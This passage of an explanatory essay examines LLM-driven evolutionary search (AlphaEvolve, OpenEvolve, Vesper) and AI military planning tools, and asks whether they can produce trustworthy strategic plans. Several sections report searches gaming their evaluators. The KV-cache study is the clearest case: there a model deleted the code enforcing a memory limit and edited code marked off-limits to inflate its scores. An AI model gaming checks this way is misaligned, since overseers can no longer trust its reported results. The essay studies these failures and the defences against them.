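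A distant evaluator might know much more, but it could also be biased, and honest forecasters would include those biases in their predictions. If it descended from the models that wrote the plans, it might share their preferences. People would also have to agree now on how to choose the evaluator, and an authority that had already built the programme might prefer one that approved of the programme.

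## What users of working systems report

Evolutionary search is already used commercially, mostly to improve computer programs. Its users have begun to report how often the search exploits their evaluators and how they detect this. Fewer reports cover plans, and the most detailed public figures come from military trials.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a user supplies: a description of the problem in words, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluation function. This function is code that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores, and AlphaEvolve can't change it. A language model then edits the programs in the usual evolutionary loop.

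For most of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, each program searched for an answer instead of producing one directly. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and was scored on the best answer it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start millions of fast trials. The programs were often hard to interpret, but mathematicians could study the answers they found.

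Researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. The system worked best when the score rose smoothly as candidates improved.

The best choice of language model depended on the problem. On an easy problem, many runs with a small model beat the published record for a few dollars, but the small model never found the most elaborate answers to a harder one. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that also used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

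In one case, the researchers obtained a proof as well as scores. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third wrote the proof in a form that a program could check exactly.

### Uses at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an announcement from May of that year, describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. These are some of the results it reports:

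| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Chip design | A circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory | Better rules in two days, where people had needed months |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less writing to storage for each request |
| Electricity grids | A model that finds workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
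| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% more accurate across 20 categories, including floods |

All these figures come from Google and its customers. Google chose them as the system's most significant successes, so they don't show how often a search fails. In each case, a computer can measure or simulate a candidate's performance soon after producing it. Better flood predictions would improve a river authority's world model, but the authority would still have to decide what to build.

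### The need for an automatic score

Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, says in *Quantify the optimization target* that a problem "is not yet ready for AlphaEvolve" if nothing can automatically give solutions a numerical score. The customer must first build a simulation or surrogate that can. This may be most of the work, as building the battle simulator was for FOX-GA.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three levels of tests. The first checks whether a program runs and is safe to run. The second checks whether its output is correct and meets the constraints, and the third measures how well it performs. A program that fails the first level gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores it.

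At the second level, the guidance favours partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, so that its score shows it is close to correct. Even for hard limits, Google Cloud recommends a penalty that grows with the distance from an acceptable solution.

For a flood programme, a gradual penalty would help the search get from a plan slightly over budget to one within it, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose the score is the damage avoided minus the cost, in millions, and the evaluator subtracts one further point for each million over budget. If each extra million spent on embankments prevents three million in damage, a plan's score still rises by one point for every million it overspends. The authority would need an exact check of the budget before accepting any programme.

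The guidance also tells customers to calculate scores with ordinary code, not a language model. This isn't possible for systems that evolve prose, such as Google's AI co-scientist, because no ordinary program can judge a research proposal.

### Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Over three months, the participants set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the support team and logged their experiments.

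The searches often failed by exploiting the evaluator. In one experiment, the search created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Another said that it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes", but the study did not measure how many hours that took.

Google's team collected common exploits and put them in a prompt for a model that criticises each experiment's set-up before the search begins. This caught some flaws early, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. One representative participant responded in the usual way, starting with short runs, changing the set-up and restarting, and moving on to runs of several days only after many such changes.

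This suggests that users learn what they want partly by seeing what the search produces from their first attempt to define it. A river authority would probably need many trial searches before its score reflected its aims, and its engineers would have to study the top programmes from each.

Partial success was also difficult to score. One participant wanted a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a geometric object. The search made little progress because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close. The support team suggested rewarding sets that cut most of the edges. The participant pointed out that cutting 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from cutting them all, so the team proposed a heavy penalty for each uncut edge. Flood defences raise the same issue, since an embankment with one gap may protect nobody.

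A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, and participants rarely read them. They looked at charts of the scores, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. Short summaries by a language model were vague but helped participants decide which programs to examine. When a run found a good result, they sometimes let it continue to see whether the result was luck or part of a new approach.

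A mathematician can often tell from a picture whether an arrangement of spheres is valid. An engineer could look at a map of the streets a simulator predicts will flood, but any errors in the simulator's predictions would also appear on the map.

The participants had help from the system's designers and no strict limit on computing power. Other users might take longer to find the flaws in their evaluators, or give up sooner. Bäuerle and colleagues also expect tools that produce ideas in ordinary language to be harder to use well, because programs are easier to validate automatically.

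### Smaller gains on new data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes that use the internal state of Google's language model Gemini to detect when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The search generated about 2,500 designs and scored them on one set of data. The researchers then tested two of the best on other data.

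The final design had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent on the test data, compared with 3.53 per cent for the starting design. It did about as well as the researchers' own best designs. However, the improvement was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested.

Kramár and colleagues attribute much of this to luck. A probe's performance depends partly on its random starting state, and they believe a large early gain in the search came from lucky starts. They reduced the problem by training each design several times and using all the results in its score. Luck may not explain the whole shortfall, because the test data were chosen to resemble real use and so differed from the search data.

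Planners may gain little by choosing among near copies, as a separate comparison shows. Researchers trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on the validation data. For a typical design, this lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with an average start. Replacing the simplest design with the best one lowered it by about 3.9 points. The 100 starts often included a much better one, but the validation scores did not identify it.

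The team also had trouble with exploits. In early runs on another task, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and the search found ways to cause missing responses. Later in the search for probe designs, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The team thinks this happened because one of its prompts asked for crazy ideas. A planner who prompts for variety could likewise get plans that are hard to follow.

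Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and comparing the results on measures that the search isn't trying to improve. If those measures improve less than the score, the user should find out why before paying for a larger run. For flood programmes, these could include how many homes the works displace, or the predicted damage in a second simulator built by another team.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in other search systems. The researchers collected 121 runs from four systems, and about half of the runs were on programming contests that have both public and private tests. The searches used the public scores, and the researchers later rescored the best programs on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the contest problems for which they had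 results. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so it is weak evidence about which system is best.

Their records also show that the final program was typically only four edits from the starting program in the contests and six in the mathematical tasks. Most of the 100 rounds in each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. If plans evolve in the same way, an engineer who knows the starting plan could review a handful of changes instead of reading the whole final plan, though each change could still affect distant parts of the plan.

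### Two policies that broke an unchecked limit

A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of text it has read. For a long text, this store, known as the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers use policies that discard the less useful entries. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

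In the final test, each policy had to discard 88 per cent of the entries. Two evolved policies scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model scored with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which entries the policies kept, and found that they kept all of them. The language model had deleted the few characters of code that cut the list of entries to the permitted length. The evaluator scored the model's answers but did not count the entries.

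When the researchers enforced the limit, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a difference the false scores had hidden. The best policy they developed with the same search system scored 84.6.

The same thing happened in a longer run. By round 1,073, the search had found a policy that obeyed a slightly easier limit and scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a policy that broke the limit by keeping every entry had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6. This time the search had rewritten code that comments in the file marked as off limits, but the software didn't enforce those comments. The search also dropped the earlier policy from its population, and the researchers had to recover it from their records.

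Poudel and colleagues now check the limit at every stage and treat a policy that breaks it as invalid rather than just poor. A river authority could make the same mistake if it ran its flood simulator without adding up the cost, because the search would then favour programmes that build everything. In "World Models", researchers found that the controllers' scores were false only when they tried the controllers in the real game, whereas the error here could be found by counting the entries, once someone thought to do so.

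People also contributed more to the best policy than the search did. The policy combines three measures of how useful an entry is. The researchers chose these measures after the search had stopped improving an earlier design. The new starting policy scored about 91.2 under the easier limit, and evolution raised this to 91.4. Four runs of 500 rounds from the older design produced no policy of the new type. If strategic plans behave the same way, the plans that engineers put into the first population could matter more than the number of generations.

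### A second agent that inspects candidates

Users can also have a separate AI agent read each candidate and reject those that exploit the evaluator. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this in a system called Vesper. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. After the evaluator scored a program, a second agent read the code and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator. Vesper did not use rejected programs as parents.

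The researchers used two language models to write the programs, and the weaker one did all the inspecting. In some runs, the agents could also consult records of earlier attempts. The table gives the best score from two runs of each kind, all with the same number of tokens:

| Model writing the programs | Records of earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best possible score without inspection |
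|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.6311 | 2.6360 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.6123 | 2.6360 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.6272 | 2.6359 |

The last column leaves out scores above 3, which are geometrically impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. When programs weren't inspected, the stronger model produced some that scored more than ten billion.

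Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Inspection kept absurd programs out of the population, but their table shows no gain over ignoring impossible scores at the end. It also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. For the weaker model, the inspector flagged nothing and the best scores were lower.

A river authority could set a similar upper limit with almost no effort. If the simulator predicts 400 million in damage without any works, no programme can prevent 500 million. But this limit would not catch an error that raises a programme's estimated savings from 200 million to 300 million. An inspector might catch it, so inspection could be more useful for plans than it was for circles.

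The experiment doesn't show how often the inspector was right. If the inspector had wrongly flagged many sound programs, the percentages in the table would look the same. The experiment also covers only one task and two models, which is little evidence for the researchers' claim that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The weaker model inspected its own programs and might have missed exploits in them, although it produced no impossible scores in the runs without inspection.

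Vesper also got a better result than OpenEvolve from fewer programs by putting more work into each one, which matters for plans because people would have fewer to review. Its agents run and correct each program before submitting it, which takes more tokens per program. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no inspection, Vesper produced 452 programs and reached 2.6360. OpenEvolve used the same model and number of tokens to produce 1,510 programs and reached 2.5414. To work this way on plans, the agents would need something to test their drafts against, such as a simulator.

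### US Air Force planning trials

The US Air Force has tested planning tools with its own personnel in a series of short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In one trial, the Air Force rated 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action as viable. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable.

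The Air Force organised the trial and published the ratings, so the evaluation was not independent. People prepared the data for the tools and finished the plans. A real staff would have to gather the data first and might find some of it missing or wrong. The 97 per cent figure comes from the best of several tools, so the optimizer's curse applies to it.

The ratings are judgements, since nobody carried out the plans against an enemy. A course of action is viable if a force could carry it out, even if it is unlikely to succeed. The low figure for people also makes it uncertain whether other experienced officers would have given the same ratings. Investors who scored the same business plans agreed with one another only weakly.

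After an earlier trial in the series, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said the tools had produced more courses of action than people had, and much faster, but not all of them were completely viable. He expected people to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. The later result may mean that the tools improved, but the trials could have differed in difficulty or how strictly the raters judged.

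Even if 97 per cent of plans are viable, someone has to find the ones that aren't. If each plan independently has a 3 per cent chance of not being viable, a set of ten has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one bad plan. An officer could check all ten, but a set of 800 would contain about 24 bad plans, and a search that favoured high-scoring plans might make those harder to recognise.

### Thunderforge

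Thunderforge is a larger American project to bring AI into military planning. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the main contract to Scale AI. The companies involved say that AI agents will make planning much faster by helping staffs draft courses of action, compare them and test them in simulations.

These claims come from the companies that sell the system and the office paying for it. They describe what the system is meant to do, not how good its plans are. The claims are hard for outsiders to check because of security restrictions, which Park and colleagues identified as a general obstacle to public evaluation of such systems. Faster drafting would give officers more plans to review, so it would save time overall only if the review took less time too.

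### What software teams can show about review

Software development offers better measurements of what happens when AI speeds up drafting. Bäuerle and colleagues cite research showing that programmers who use AI write less code themselves and spend considerable effort checking the model's code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code people write with how much software they release, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same team, it would do about 2.2 times as much coding for each release as before.

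Review is one possible reason for the gap, which would fit the model by Catalini and colleagues in which production gets cheaper but verification does not. But the figures don't separate review from other causes. Programmers may write more experimental code that they never meant to release, put more into each release, or have to wait for decisions about what the software should do. Public consultation and land purchases could cause similar delays for a river authority, and reviewing its plans faster wouldn't shorten them.

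A large program, like a strategic plan, can be too long for one person to read. In both, a small change in one part can break another, and a reviewer may approve something that looks right but isn't. Software teams limit how much each reviewer reads, for example by dividing work into small changes and running automatic tests before a person looks at it.

But a strategic plan cannot be tested as software can. Planners can only simulate a flood programme before carrying it out, whereas programmers can run the actual code thousands of times before releasing it. A mistake in the flood programme may stay hidden until the first severe storm, while many software mistakes show up within days and the team can often restore the previous version.

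Reviewing a strategic plan is therefore probably harder than reviewing code of the same length, and the software figures can't show how much harder. Software teams often release a change to a few users first, and the authority could do something similar with some of its works. It could build one retention basin and compare river levels over the next two winters with the simulator's predictions. That would test part of the river model, but not whether upstream districts would respond to a tidal barrier by raising their own banks.
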